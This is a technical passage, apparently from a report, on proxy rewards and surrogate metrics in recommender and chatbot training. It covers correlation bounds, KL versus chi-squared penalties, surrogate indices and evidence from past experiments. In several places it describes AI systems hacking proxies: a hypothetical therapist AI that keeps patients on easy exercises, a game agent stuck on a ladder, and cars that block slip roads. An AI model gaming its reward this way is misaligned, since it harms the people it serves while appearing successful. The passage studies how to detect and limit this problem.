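| Stay at the intermediate goal | −1 | 1 |

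Training on the proxy therefore produces a system that reaches the intermediate goal and stays there forever, which is the worst possible result. Yet the correlation between the two rewards is 0.9998 under the policy that always moves, so a team that checked the proxy on that policy's data would have found it almost perfect.

The problem arises because the environment lets the system collect the intermediate reward repeatedly but reach the final goal only rarely. Marklund and colleagues describe an imaginary AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on professional therapists' choices. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a good early step, so the proxy rewards it. A cured patient leaves and earns the system no more reward, so the system keeps asking for one-minute exercises and never makes them longer. They also cite an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's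 Revenge*, in which a system trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key.

Ratings can produce this error unintentionally. The usual method of learning a reward assumes that people choose between two pieces of behaviour according to the benefits within each piece. If they consider what will probably follow, the learned reward includes those expectations. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, the method learns the expected future benefit of each state and treats it as an immediate reward. Their theorems on the resulting harm cover only the three-state example, and we don't yet know how often real services meet its conditions.

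A team can test for the problem without measuring satisfaction precisely. If one in five learners who finished their lessons used to become fluent, the team should check whether that rate holds under the new policy. It should also look for rewarded steps that people now repeat without getting further.

### A guarantee from correlation

The results so far mostly describe how proxies fail. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, gives conditions under which maximising a proxy can raise the true reward. It assumes only that the two are correlated under the reference policy, and it limits how far the new policy may depart from that policy. A tighter version of its bound takes only a few lines to derive.

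Let P and T be the proxy and true reward for each combination of situation and action. Shift and rescale both so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation. Let w be the proportional change in how often a combination occurs under the new policy, so that w is 0.5 for something that becomes 50 per cent more common and −1 for something that disappears. Then, with all averages taken under the reference policy,

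average of w² = D

average of wP = g

average of wT = true gain.

D is the chi-squared distance between the two policies, and g is the gain in the proxy.

1. Split the true reward into a part that the proxy predicts and a remainder: T = rP + √(1 − r²) U. U has standard deviation 1 and no correlation with P. The true gain is therefore rg + √(1 − r²) times the average of wU.
2. Split the change in policy in the same way: w = gP + v, where v has no correlation with P. Since the average of w² is D, the average of v² is D − g².
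3. Because U and P are uncorrelated, the average of wU equals the average of vU. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this cannot be lower than −√(D − g²). It is that low when the policy moves as directly as possible towards things that the proxy overrates.

Together these steps give

true gain ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) √(D − g²).

The published bound is (g − √((1 − r²)D))/r. It is looser, but both bounds become positive when g exceeds √((1 − r²)D). Here are both for r = 0.6 and D = 1, in standard deviations.

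| Proxy gain g | Tighter bound on true gain | Published bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| 1.0 | +0.60 | +0.33 |

With a gain of 0.6 the true reward may or may not rise, but with a gain of 0.9 it must. The greatest proxy gain possible for a policy change of a given size is √D, and the true reward is guaranteed to rise only if g is a large enough share of that maximum. The required share is 95 per cent for a correlation of 0.3, 80 per cent for 0.6 and 44 per cent for 0.9.

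The earlier example of misleading artwork shows how the bound separates good changes from bad ones. In that example, good matches get 10 clicks per 100 showings, poor matches get 4, and the harmful misleading titles get 15. Suppose the reference policy shows a misleading title once in every 1,000 showings and splits the rest equally between good and poor matches. Under this policy, the correlation between titles' average clicks and average benefit is 0.95.

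| New policy | D | Proxy gain | Lower bound on true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% good and 30% poor matches, misleading titles still 1 in 1,000 | 0.16 | +0.40 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Misleading titles only | 999 | +2.66 | −7.14 | −7.14 |

The bound guarantees an increase in true reward for better matching but not for the second policy, which does exactly as badly as the bound allows. If the reference policy had never shown a misleading title, D would have been infinite and the bound would not have applied.

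Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √D. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens, which encourages the new policy to stay close to the reference, according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). They tried the method in five simulated settings where unrestricted training had made the true reward worse. In one, a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy, self-driving cars had learned to block the slip roads to keep motorway traffic flowing freely. With the best penalty, the true reward rose above the reference policy's level in all five settings. In the chatbot setting it rose from 16.4 to 16.9, compared with 9.2 without a penalty, but the "true" reward there was the score from a larger reward model, not a measure of people's satisfaction.

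### What the guarantee assumes

To use the bound, a team has to know r, and a small sample can give a badly wrong estimate of it. In the artwork example, a random sample of 500 showings has a 61 per cent chance of containing no misleading title. The team would then calculate a correlation of exactly 1, and the bound would imply that every gain in clicks was a gain in satisfaction. Random noise in satisfaction ratings is less dangerous because it usually lowers the measured correlation, which weakens the bound's guarantee.

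The true reward function must also stay the same when the policy changes. This assumption fails in the example of Bob, whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist. A team could restore it by including people's beliefs in the description of each situation. But if the reference policy rarely converted users to conspiracy theories, a policy that converted many would have a very large D. Unrecorded causes of satisfaction create a similar problem, which also affects the surrogacy assumption.

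Distance from the reference policy is harder to control over months than over a single choice. *Correlated Proxies* includes a simulation of diabetes treatment in which a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a guarantee in such settings, so D has to include the situations that the policy leads to. They estimate D with a second network that learns to distinguish the two policies' data. A team could do the same with members' viewing histories, but the estimate adds another source of error.

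The bound also assumes that satisfaction is a sum of contributions from separate moments. If satisfaction instead depends on the whole sequence of recommendations, the team must compare the probabilities of entire sequences. For T independent choices, each with a distance D, the total distance is (1 + D)ᵀ − 1. For the better-matching policy, with a D of 0.16, this would reach about 2.8 million after 100 recommendations, making the guarantee worthless.

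Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound may not guarantee that a good policy improves the true reward. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is at or below zero for every policy. In such a case, a team that required the guarantee would keep its reference policy and miss the improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same standard of safety, that maximising the proxy should leave the true reward no lower than under the reference policy, so a policy that serves people no better than the old one counts as safe.

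### Heavy-tailed errors

Chatbot developers usually limit how far the policy changes with a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the new policy's answers. Whether a KL penalty protects the true reward depends on how common extreme errors in the proxy are. Kwa and colleagues studied heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are rare but much more frequent than under a bell curve.

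Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus an unrelated error, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. A new policy can give answers whose proxy error is enormous slightly more often.

| Answers selected | Old frequency | New frequency | Proxy gain | KL divergence | Chi-squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| Error above 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.03 | 10¹² |
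| Error above 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 1 in 10,000 | 150,000 | 0.005 | 10¹⁹ |

The proxy gain grows without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, and the true reward does not improve. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 from errors alone would require a KL divergence of at least 112, which an ordinary KL penalty would prevent. The chi-squared distance limits the gain in both cases, as long as the proxy has a finite standard deviation, because a gain of g standard deviations requires a chi-squared distance of at least g². An answer that becomes a thousand times more likely counts for about 7 (the logarithm of 1,000) in the KL average, but for about 1,000 in the chi-squared distance.

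Real scores have a maximum, so the case in the last row of the table won't occur in practice. But a proxy with occasional very large errors can behave as the first row describes. A random sample of answers would almost never include those errors, so a verifier should have people judge the highest-scoring answers.

### How much of this real training reaches

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses a very capable system that searches every possible policy. The paper assumes that the system knows its environment well and that its proxy scores only outcomes, not the actions that produced them. A system that acts at random does little good or harm. But under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system brings about a catastrophe with virtually any fixed proxy of this kind, unless its designers provide an impractically large amount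 of information about the true reward. This information is measured in bits, and a person who chooses between two answers supplies at most one. The paper also shows that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount both prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

Real training tries only a tiny fraction of the possible policies, which is the best reply to such pessimism. Skalse and colleagues note of their own theorem that a pair of rewards can be hackable because of two policies that no training run would ever produce, and they stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They also judged in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking, though it took some care. A recommender that makes modest changes to last month's policy may never come near the policies where its proxy fails.

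This reply works well against the theorem on unhackability, since it is hard to see why training would replace a decent title with a coin toss between the best and the worst. It works less well against omitted features and rewards for intermediate steps, where the harmful policies have the highest proxy scores and training favours high scores. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who deliberately built flawed proxies for several simulated environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Because the flaws were deliberate, the proportion does not carry over to commercial services, but the experiments show that ordinary training can find harmful policies without searching every possible policy.

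The number of policies that training reaches also depends on the model, as Netflix's trouble with more powerful models suggests. In measured over-optimisation curves, the true reward rises at first and then falls as training continues. A team that relies on the reply is therefore making a claim about its own training runs. It can check that claim after each run by estimating D and asking people about the recommendations or answers whose frequency rose most.

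## Causal assumptions that let a short-term measure stand in for a long-term effect

A randomised experiment can show within two weeks that a new policy makes people watch more. To infer whether those people will be more satisfied in six months, a team has to assume something about how early results lead to later ones. Medical researchers faced this problem first. A cancer trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so researchers often measure tumour size instead. Statisticians call this kind of measure a surrogate, meaning a short-term measure used to infer a treatment's effect on a long-term outcome.

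### From Prentice's criterion to the surrogate index

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for surrogates. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome should be unrelated to which treatment they received. Suppose a drug shrinks tumours but also damages the heart. Among patients whose tumours are the same size, those who took the drug will tend to die sooner, so tumour size fails the criterion.

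*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) builds on this criterion by combining several surrogates and using two datasets, neither of which contains all the variables.

| | Change or no change (W) | Surrogates (S) | Starting characteristics (X) | Long-term satisfaction (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New experiment (G = E) | known | known | known | not yet known |
| Historical data (G = O) | unknown | known | known | known |

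W is 1 for people who get the change and 0 for everyone else. Y(1) is a person's satisfaction if they get the change, and Y(0) is their satisfaction if they don't. S(1) and S(0) are the values of S in the same two cases. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". The method needs three assumptions.

- **Randomisation:** W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, in the experiment. Among people with the same starting characteristics, chance decides who gets the change.
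- **Surrogacy:** W ⊥ Y | S, X, in the experiment. This is Prentice's criterion. Once we know the surrogates and a person's starting characteristics, the treatment says nothing more about the long-term outcome.
- **Comparability:** G ⊥ Y | S, X. The relation between surrogates and long-term outcome is the same in the historical data as in the new experiment. Every combination of S and X in the experiment must also occur in the historical data.

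The long-term effect then follows in four steps.

1. Because assignment is random, the average of Y(w) equals the average outcome in arm w of the experiment, E[Y | W = w, E]. (To keep the formulas short, suppose that assignment does not depend on X.)
2. This average does not change if we first average within groups of people who have the same S and X, then average over the groups: E[ E[Y | S, X, W = w, E] | W = w, E ].
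3. By surrogacy, W makes no difference to the inner average, which becomes E[Y | S, X, E].
4. By comparability, the team can take the inner average from the historical data instead: μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X, O].

The function μ is the surrogate index, and

long-term effect = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1, E] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0, E].

The team fits a model that predicts satisfaction from S and X in the historical data, applies it to everyone in the new experiment, and compares the average predictions in the two arms. If the model is linear, this is the same as multiplying the change's effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's coefficient and summing the results. The team can also use the index as a proxy reward. Its weights then come from data, whereas the weights in a reward like Netflix's f(play, complete, thumb) come from a hypothesis about what satisfies people.

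### Two ways to get the sign wrong

Suppose a streaming service uses one surrogate, weekly hours of viewing, and its historical data give

satisfaction = 40 + 2 × weekly hours.

A new algorithm raises average viewing from 10 hours to 12. The index therefore predicts that satisfaction will rise from 60 to 64, but satisfaction falls to 58. This could happen for two different reasons.

The first possibility is direct harm. Each hour of viewing really does raise satisfaction by 2 points, but the new algorithm also recommends more upsetting programmes, which lower it by 6 points however much people watch. Satisfaction is then 40 + 2 × 12 − 6 = 58.

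The second is confounding by free time. Let u be the hours a person has free for viewing, and suppose that

satisfaction = 40 − weekly hours + 3u.

In this example, a person's satisfaction score starts at 40. Each weekly hour of free time adds 3 points, and each hour of viewing subtracts a point. Under the old algorithm, people spend exactly their free time viewing, so satisfaction rises by 2 points per hour of viewing in the historical data. The new algorithm adds 2 hours of viewing but no free time. The average person, who has 10 hours of free time, now views for 12 hours and scores 40 − 12 + 3 × 10 = 58, down from 60.

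The short-term data are identical in both cases, with the same historical line and the same 2 extra hours in the experiment. Even six months later, satisfaction in the new arm is 34 + 2 × weekly hours in both cases. The team would know by then that the change did harm, but not whether to remove the upsetting programmes and keep the extra hours, or to cut the hours.

Surrogacy fails in both cases. In the direct-harm case, part of the change's effect on satisfaction bypasses hours. In the free-time case, the change affects satisfaction only through hours, but among people who watch the same number of hours, the arm still indicates how much free time they have. Someone who watches 12 hours has 10 hours free in the new arm and 12 in the old arm. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits surrogacy into two requirements. The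 whole effect must pass through the surrogates, and the surrogates must share no hidden cause with the long-term outcome. Randomising the change does not guarantee the second requirement, because the hours themselves are not randomised.

Bias from free time is a realistic worry. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from online platforms and universities discussed how to predict long-term effects. The participants broadly expected this kind of bias in an index fitted to usage data, and those from media platforms questioned whether anyone could ever eliminate it.

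A team cannot detect the problem from the two datasets. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications when no dataset contains both W and Y. A team can still put bounds on some of the bias, and it can test the assumptions once long-term outcomes arrive. If surrogacy or comparability fails, the calculation still correctly estimates the change's effect on the index. The service's algorithm did raise the index by 4 points, but this is weak evidence about satisfaction.

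A surrogate can also pass Prentice's criterion for one change and fail it for the next. Suppose that free time is the hidden cause and that the new algorithm also directly raises satisfaction by 6 points. Satisfaction in the new arm is then 40 + 2 × weekly hours, exactly as in the old arm, so the criterion holds and the prediction of +4 is right. But each additional hour still lowers satisfaction by a point, so the next change that adds 2 hours without the direct benefit will lower it by 2. As *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns, meeting Prentice's criteria does not guarantee a causal relationship between the effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome.

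### What extra surrogates can fix

Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates because a treatment may work through several channels. A school programme may raise later wages through mathematics, language and social skills, so mathematics test scores alone would miss part of its effect. They also describe a clickbait advertisement that draws clicks from people with no interest in the product. If the historical data come from informative advertisements, clicks will predict purchases in those data, so an index based on clicks alone will overestimate the clickbait's effect on purchases. Adding time spent on the seller's website should reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake leave quickly.

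The streaming service could catch the upsetting programmes in the same way, by asking people after a week how they felt about what they watched. Extra surrogates do less to account for differences in free time, because people with more free time also have more sessions, active days and completed series. Recording each person's viewing before the change helps more, since it partly shows how much free time they have. The team then also needs historical cases in which similar people watched more or less for unrelated reasons.

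A job-training trial shows how well the index can work. GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s, helped welfare recipients find work, and researchers followed participants for nine years. Athey and colleagues treated the Riverside site as a new experiment and hid its long-term outcomes. They used three other sites as historical data and hid who had received the training. They then used employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters to predict the effect on average employment over 36 quarters. The true effect was 6.4 percentage points.

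| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the long-term effect, while the effect measured up to then was almost twice as large. This result is a little less impressive than it looks because the 36-quarter average includes the first six quarters, which contribute about 2 of its 6.4 points. A team that uses behaviour in week two to predict satisfaction in month six doesn't have this advantage, because the early behaviour isn't part of the outcome.

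The one-quarter estimate of 1.1 had a standard error of only 0.3, and its 95 per cent confidence interval, about 0.5 to 1.7, was far from the true value. An index gives more precise estimates because it discards all the variation in the long-term outcome that its surrogates do not predict. With six quarters, the standard error was 35 per cent smaller than in the full nine-year comparison. But an index discards the most variation when its surrogates are poor predictors. Sigerson and colleagues warn that these narrow intervals exclude error from hidden confounding, and that a precise estimate that later proves wrong can greatly erode trust.

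The closest evidence for services like Netflix comes from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), which compared index-based results with observed ones and found that they agreed about statistical significance roughly 95 per cent of the time.

### The surrogate paradox

The direct-harm example is a surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment still harms the outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia described the paradox in 2007, and *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) notes that it can occur even in randomised trials. The free-time example fits this definition only loosely, because longer viewing predicts satisfaction there without improving it.

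The paradox can also arise without direct harm or confounding. Suppose every extra hour of viewing makes every member more satisfied. A new algorithm promotes long drama series and pushes documentaries down the page. Half the members like drama and watch 4 more hours. They already watch a lot, so each extra hour raises their satisfaction by only 0.5 points. The other half like documentaries and watch 2 fewer hours, and each lost hour lowers their satisfaction by 3 points.

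| Members | Change in hours | Value of an hour | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama half | +4 | 0.5 | +2 |
| Documentary half | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| Average | +1 | 1.75 | −2 |

Average viewing rises by an hour and average satisfaction falls by 2 points. Even if the service had run an ideal experiment that randomly gave people extra hours, it would have predicted a gain of 1.75 points from the new algorithm, because it would have correctly found that an extra hour adds 1.75 points on average. The prediction fails because the people whose viewing increases are not the people who benefit most from viewing.

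If the service records each member's taste in X, it can estimate a separate slope for each half, and the index gives the correct −2. But the service has to know in advance which characteristic matters, and it may not have recorded it.

In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described how the surrogate paradox can arise. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three of his questions for judging the risk: whether the treatment might harm the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate; whether confounding might explain why the surrogate and the outcome rise together; and whether the treatment might change the surrogate for different people from those whose outcome depends on it. A team can ask all three about a proxy before running any experiment. The answers rest on judgement, though *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*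 (2016) offers conditions that involve only observed data.

*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* cites a proof by Ju and Geng (2010) that a surrogate can avoid the paradox for average effects and still mislead about the distribution of outcomes. For instance, average satisfaction could rise as predicted while the number of very unhappy members also rises.

Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop did not consider it a common concern that short-run and long-run effects might have opposite signs. That is reassuring about ordinary product changes, but less so about policies selected during training for their high scores.

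### When the treatment is a policy

An A/B test needs surrogacy and comparability for one change. Training needs them for every policy it might produce. Write E_π[Y | S, X] for the average satisfaction, under policy π, of people with given surrogates and characteristics. The requirement becomes

E_π[Y | S, X] = μ(S, X) for every policy π that training can reach.

If this holds, the average index equals the average satisfaction under any of these policies. A system that maximises the index then also maximises satisfaction, so the optimisation claim is true.

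The requirement is stricter than a team needs. If a policy raises the index by 4 points, satisfaction still rises unless the index overstates the gain by 4 points or more. But most of the policies in question do not exist yet, so nobody can check them, and training favours the ones whose gains the index overstates.

One workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60, and then sends people a notification every 7 days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of new members used to return on day 7, and that 60 per cent of those were still active on day 60, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The index, which is the predicted share of members still active on day 60, was then 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36 per cent. With a notification on day 7, 80 per cent return and the index rises to 52 per cent. If the notification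 changes nobody's interest in the service, 36 per cent will still be active on day 60, because the extra returns on day 7 are responses to the message rather than signs of interest.

Sigerson and colleagues report that participants generally agreed that an index performs well only among experiments of the same class. An index learned from notification experiments could be very misleading about changes to ranking, and even an index for notifications can become outdated as the notifications change. A team that trains a policy on an index therefore has to determine which class the policy belongs to. If the policy matches films to tastes better, it may resemble earlier changes to matching, but if it has learned to use notifications, autoplay or misleading artwork, it belongs to a different class, even if it came from the same training run.

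The streaming service's formula predicts a satisfaction of 160 for someone who watches 60 hours a week, even if nobody in the historical data watched more than 30. The comparability assumption excludes such cases, but a training procedure will push toward them unless engineers limit it to the observed range.

Some direct evidence suggests that training on an index can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index of 18-month revenue to train a policy that chose which customers to target. After the first month of data, treatment effect estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. By contrast, policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. Sigerson and colleagues add that the policy trained on the index gave similar results to one trained on the true outcome,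 but that the test comparing them had low power and could have missed a real difference. A policy that only chooses whom to target also has far fewer ways to exploit its score than one that chooses everything a person sees.

### Changes that keep acting after the measurement

The surrogate index suits the GAIN trial partly because job training ends, whereas a recommendation algorithm usually stays in place. An experiment may measure surrogates in the first week, but a permanent change keeps affecting people for the next six months, and those later effects do not pass through the first week's surrogates. Two people with the same first week but different algorithms will see different recommendations from then on. Knowing which algorithm each person has therefore helps predict their satisfaction, which violates the surrogacy assumption.

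A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose each member is either content or fed up. Under the old algorithm, 5 per cent of content members become fed up each week and 20 per cent of fed-up members recover, so the share of content members settles at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 80 per cent. Under the new algorithm, 8 per cent of content members become fed up each week, with the same recovery rate.

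| | Share content after 1 week | Share content after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 80% | 80% |
| New algorithm | 77.6% | 71.4% |
| True effect | −2.4 points | −8.6 points |
| Effect predicted by the index | | less than 0.01 points |

The index predicts almost no effect because it is based on people who stayed on the old algorithm. Among them, someone who was fed up in the first week is almost as likely as anyone else to be content in the twenty-sixth. The index correctly predicts what would happen if members used the new algorithm for one week and then went back to the old one, but not what would happen if they stayed on the new one.

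Measuring more surrogates in the first week would not help, because the model has no hidden characteristics for them to reveal. The team needs either to measure for longer or to make an assumption about how the change continues to act.

Many recommendation systems retrain on the data they collect, so the algorithm that members use in month six may differ from the one in the experiment, even if no engineer has changed it. Sigerson and colleagues suggest treating such a case as a sequence of treatments, W₁, W₂, W₃ and so on, and comparing whole sequences, but they list the problem as open.

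### Correcting for a hidden cause

Several methods replace part of the surrogacy assumption with one that may be easier to defend. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) allows for a hidden cause, such as free time, if the team has two noisy indicators of it.

Suppose the streaming service asks new members how many hours a week they have free for viewing, and a separate survey in the historical data records how many evenings they spend at home. Both answers reflect free time with some error, and the errors are unrelated. Suppose also that weekly viewing hours depend partly on things other than free time, since otherwise no method could separate the two.

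Adding both answers to X as ordinary controls removes only part of the confounding, because each answer is a noisy measure of free time. The proximal method uses one answer to correct for the noise in the other.

1. In the historical data, predict each person's joining answer from their evenings at home and their weekly hours.
2. Fit satisfaction to weekly hours and this predicted answer. The error in the joining answer has averaged out of the prediction, so the fit recovers the true relation: satisfaction = 40 − weekly hours + 3 × joining answer.
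3. Apply this formula to everyone in the new experiment, using their actual joining answers, and compare the arms. Random assignment makes the average answer equal in both arms, so the 2 extra hours give an effect of −2, which is correct.

Hung and Chen tested the method on Job Corps, a large American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the participants of a randomised trial in half at random, then hid the long-term outcome in one half and the treatment in the other. Their surrogates were earnings and employment in years two and three, and the long-term outcome was weekly earnings in year four.

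| Method | Estimated effect on weekly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison in the trial | $15.30 | 5.49 |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 | 3.70 |
| Standard index with both indicators as controls | $7.30 | 3.69 |
| Proximal surrogate index | $16.43 | 7.92 |

They suggest that the standard index went wrong because trainees give up early earnings to earn more later, while more able people earn more throughout. The historical relation between early and later earnings combines both effects, so the index treats trainees' low early earnings as a sign of low ability. An AI tutor that makes people work harder at first could cause the same error, because their early frustration would look like a sign of a poor lesson.

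The proximal estimate is close to the trial's result, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, about $1 to $32, includes the standard estimate as well. The choice of indicators, a school-equivalency certificate and whether English was the person's mother tongue, is also questionable. The certificate must not affect early employment except by reflecting the hidden cause, but an employer may well ask to see it. Fluent English must not affect later earnings once earlier work and the hidden cause are accounted for, which is doubtful.

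The method also requires that the treatment affect the long-term outcome only through the surrogates, so the method would not have detected the upsetting programmes. The indicators must distinguish all the relevant differences in the hidden cause, which a yes-or-no question about free evenings could not do if members differed in many ways that mattered. Finally, the answer members gave on joining must relate to free time in the same way in the historical data and the new experiment.

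### Many noisy measures of a hidden state

A large service may record hundreds of early measures, none of which is a good surrogate alone. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) assumes that a change to the service affects the long-term outcome only through a hidden state, such as customer satisfaction. Clicks, session lengths and purchases are noisy measures of that state.

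Noise makes a surrogate index underestimate the effect. If the state has variance σ_S² and each of k measures adds independent noise with variance σ_E², the index recovers

kσ_S² / (kσ_S² + σ_E²)

of the true effect. If the noise has four times the variance of the state, one measure recovers 20 per cent of the effect, four recover 50 per cent and thirty-six recover 90 per cent. With so many overlapping measures, ordinary regression becomes unstable, and Lal and colleagues recommend ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients. This causes some further underestimation in exchange for less random error. On the GAIN data, their estimates came closer to the true effect as they added more quarters and more kinds of measure.

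The estimate has the right sign when there is a single hidden state, but it can have the wrong sign when there are several, because the index shrinks each state's contribution by a different factor. Suppose a change increases enjoyment, which adds 4 points in the long run, and also increases regret, which subtracts 6. The service has plenty of data on enjoyment and recovers 90 per cent of its effect, but it has little data on regret and recovers only 20 per cent. The estimate is 0.9 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = +2.4, while the true effect is 4 − 6 = −2.

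According to Lal and colleagues, the most helpful measures to add are those of the states that the existing data cover worst, and redundant measures of a well-covered state do not help. For most services, asking users a short question about regret would probably help more than adding another hundred engagement metrics.

The model also assumes there is no confounding between the hidden state and the long-term outcome, so a confounder such as free time remains a problem unless it is part of the state. It further assumes that the change affects the measures only through the state. Autoplay violates this assumption because it adds plays without making anyone more interested.

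### Linear and Markov models

Linear mediation accepts that the surrogates may carry only part of an effect. In the simplest version,

effect on satisfaction = b × effect on hours + d,

where b is the causal value of an hour and d is whatever the change does by other routes, including anything it does after the measurement. Confounding in usage logs makes it hard to learn b from them. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) turns to past experiments instead. Each one shifted hours at random, for reasons that had nothing to do with free time, so differences between experiments can reveal b.

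When direct effects exist, this works only if d is unrelated to the effect on hours across the experiments. Geneticists call this the InSIDE assumption, and Sigerson and colleagues say it can make estimates credible for permanent changes. The method then estimates the part of the effect that passes through the surrogates. In the direct-harm example, b is 2 and the method correctly gives +4 for that part, but d is −6, so satisfaction falls. If d averages zero over past changes, +4 is a reasonable guess for a typical change. It is a poor guess for a policy trained to increase hours, because the policies that increase hours most may do so by harmful means, which would make d related to the effect on hours.

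A Markov model deals with lasting changes more directly. It assumes that a person's current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. In the example of content and fed-up members, a team that observed both states during the experiment would see 8 per cent of content members become fed up in a week, instead of 5. Applying that rate every week gives the correct long-run share of 71.4 per cent, whereas the surrogate index had predicted almost no effect.

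This works only if the team observes the state. In the model of Chocolate and Kale items, the running total p is a Markov state, but no service can observe it. If members' patience wears down slowly and the data record only whether they are content this week, the first week's rates will look harmless and the projection will be too optimistic.

The rates must also stay the same for months. Suppose members dislike the new layout for four weeks and then get used to it, so that the weekly rate returns to 5 per cent. By week 26 about 80 per cent will be content again, and the projected loss of almost 9 points will not occur.

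## What collections of past experiments show about proxies

A team that has run many experiments can check a proxy without knowing how it leads to satisfaction. The team treats each past experiment as one data point and tests whether early effects on the proxy predicted later effects on the outcome. If they did, the team can expect the same of the next experiment, as long as it resembles the earlier ones. This assumption of resemblance replaces the surrogacy assumption. Medical statisticians developed the approach after some surrogates had failed badly.

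### What medicine learned from a failed surrogate

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. Its researchers admitted only patients whose irregular beats had already subsided on one of the drugs, then randomly gave them that drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the irregular beats, which doctors had used as a surrogate for the risk of death.

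The doctors had relied on an association across patients. In 2000, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed also measuring the association across trials. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. They then calculate how much of the variation in the outcome effects is explained by the surrogate effects. This share, called the trial-level R², ranges from 0 to 1.

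A surrogate can be associated with survival across patients but not across trials. Suppose six trials each test a different drug, and in every trial patients with fewer irregular beats live longer. Three of the drugs cut irregular beats by 30 per cent and the other three by 80 per cent, but in both groups the three drugs change the survival rate by +2, 0 and −2 points. The trial-level R² is zero, so the surrogate is useless for choosing a drug, even though it predicts which patients will live longer. The association across patients therefore supports only the correlation claim, and the intervention claim has to be judged by the association across trials.

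Comparing results across trials also accounts for harms that bypass the surrogate, even unknown ones, because they make outcomes harder to predict from it. But this works only for the kinds of treatment in the trials, so regulators accept a surrogate for a particular use. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a table of accepted surrogates that specifies the disease, the patients and how the drug works. For example, statins lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Torcetrapib, which works differently, also lowered LDL cholesterol by about a quarter, but Barter and colleagues reported in 2007 that 93 patients died on torcetrapib and 59 in the comparison group.

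### Scoring a proxy on past A/B tests

Online platforms run far more experiments than medical researchers run trials. Platforms with over ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues used 307 A/B tests of a recommender to score proxies at Google.

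Their score, proxy quality, is the correlation between a change's estimated effect on the proxy and its true effect on the long-term outcome. The team will see only the estimate. Let N be the change's true effect on the outcome and P its true effect on the proxy. The estimate is P + e, where e is random error with variance V.

1. The error is unrelated to the true effects, so the covariance of N with P + e is the same as its covariance with P.
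2. The variance of P + e is Var(P) + V.
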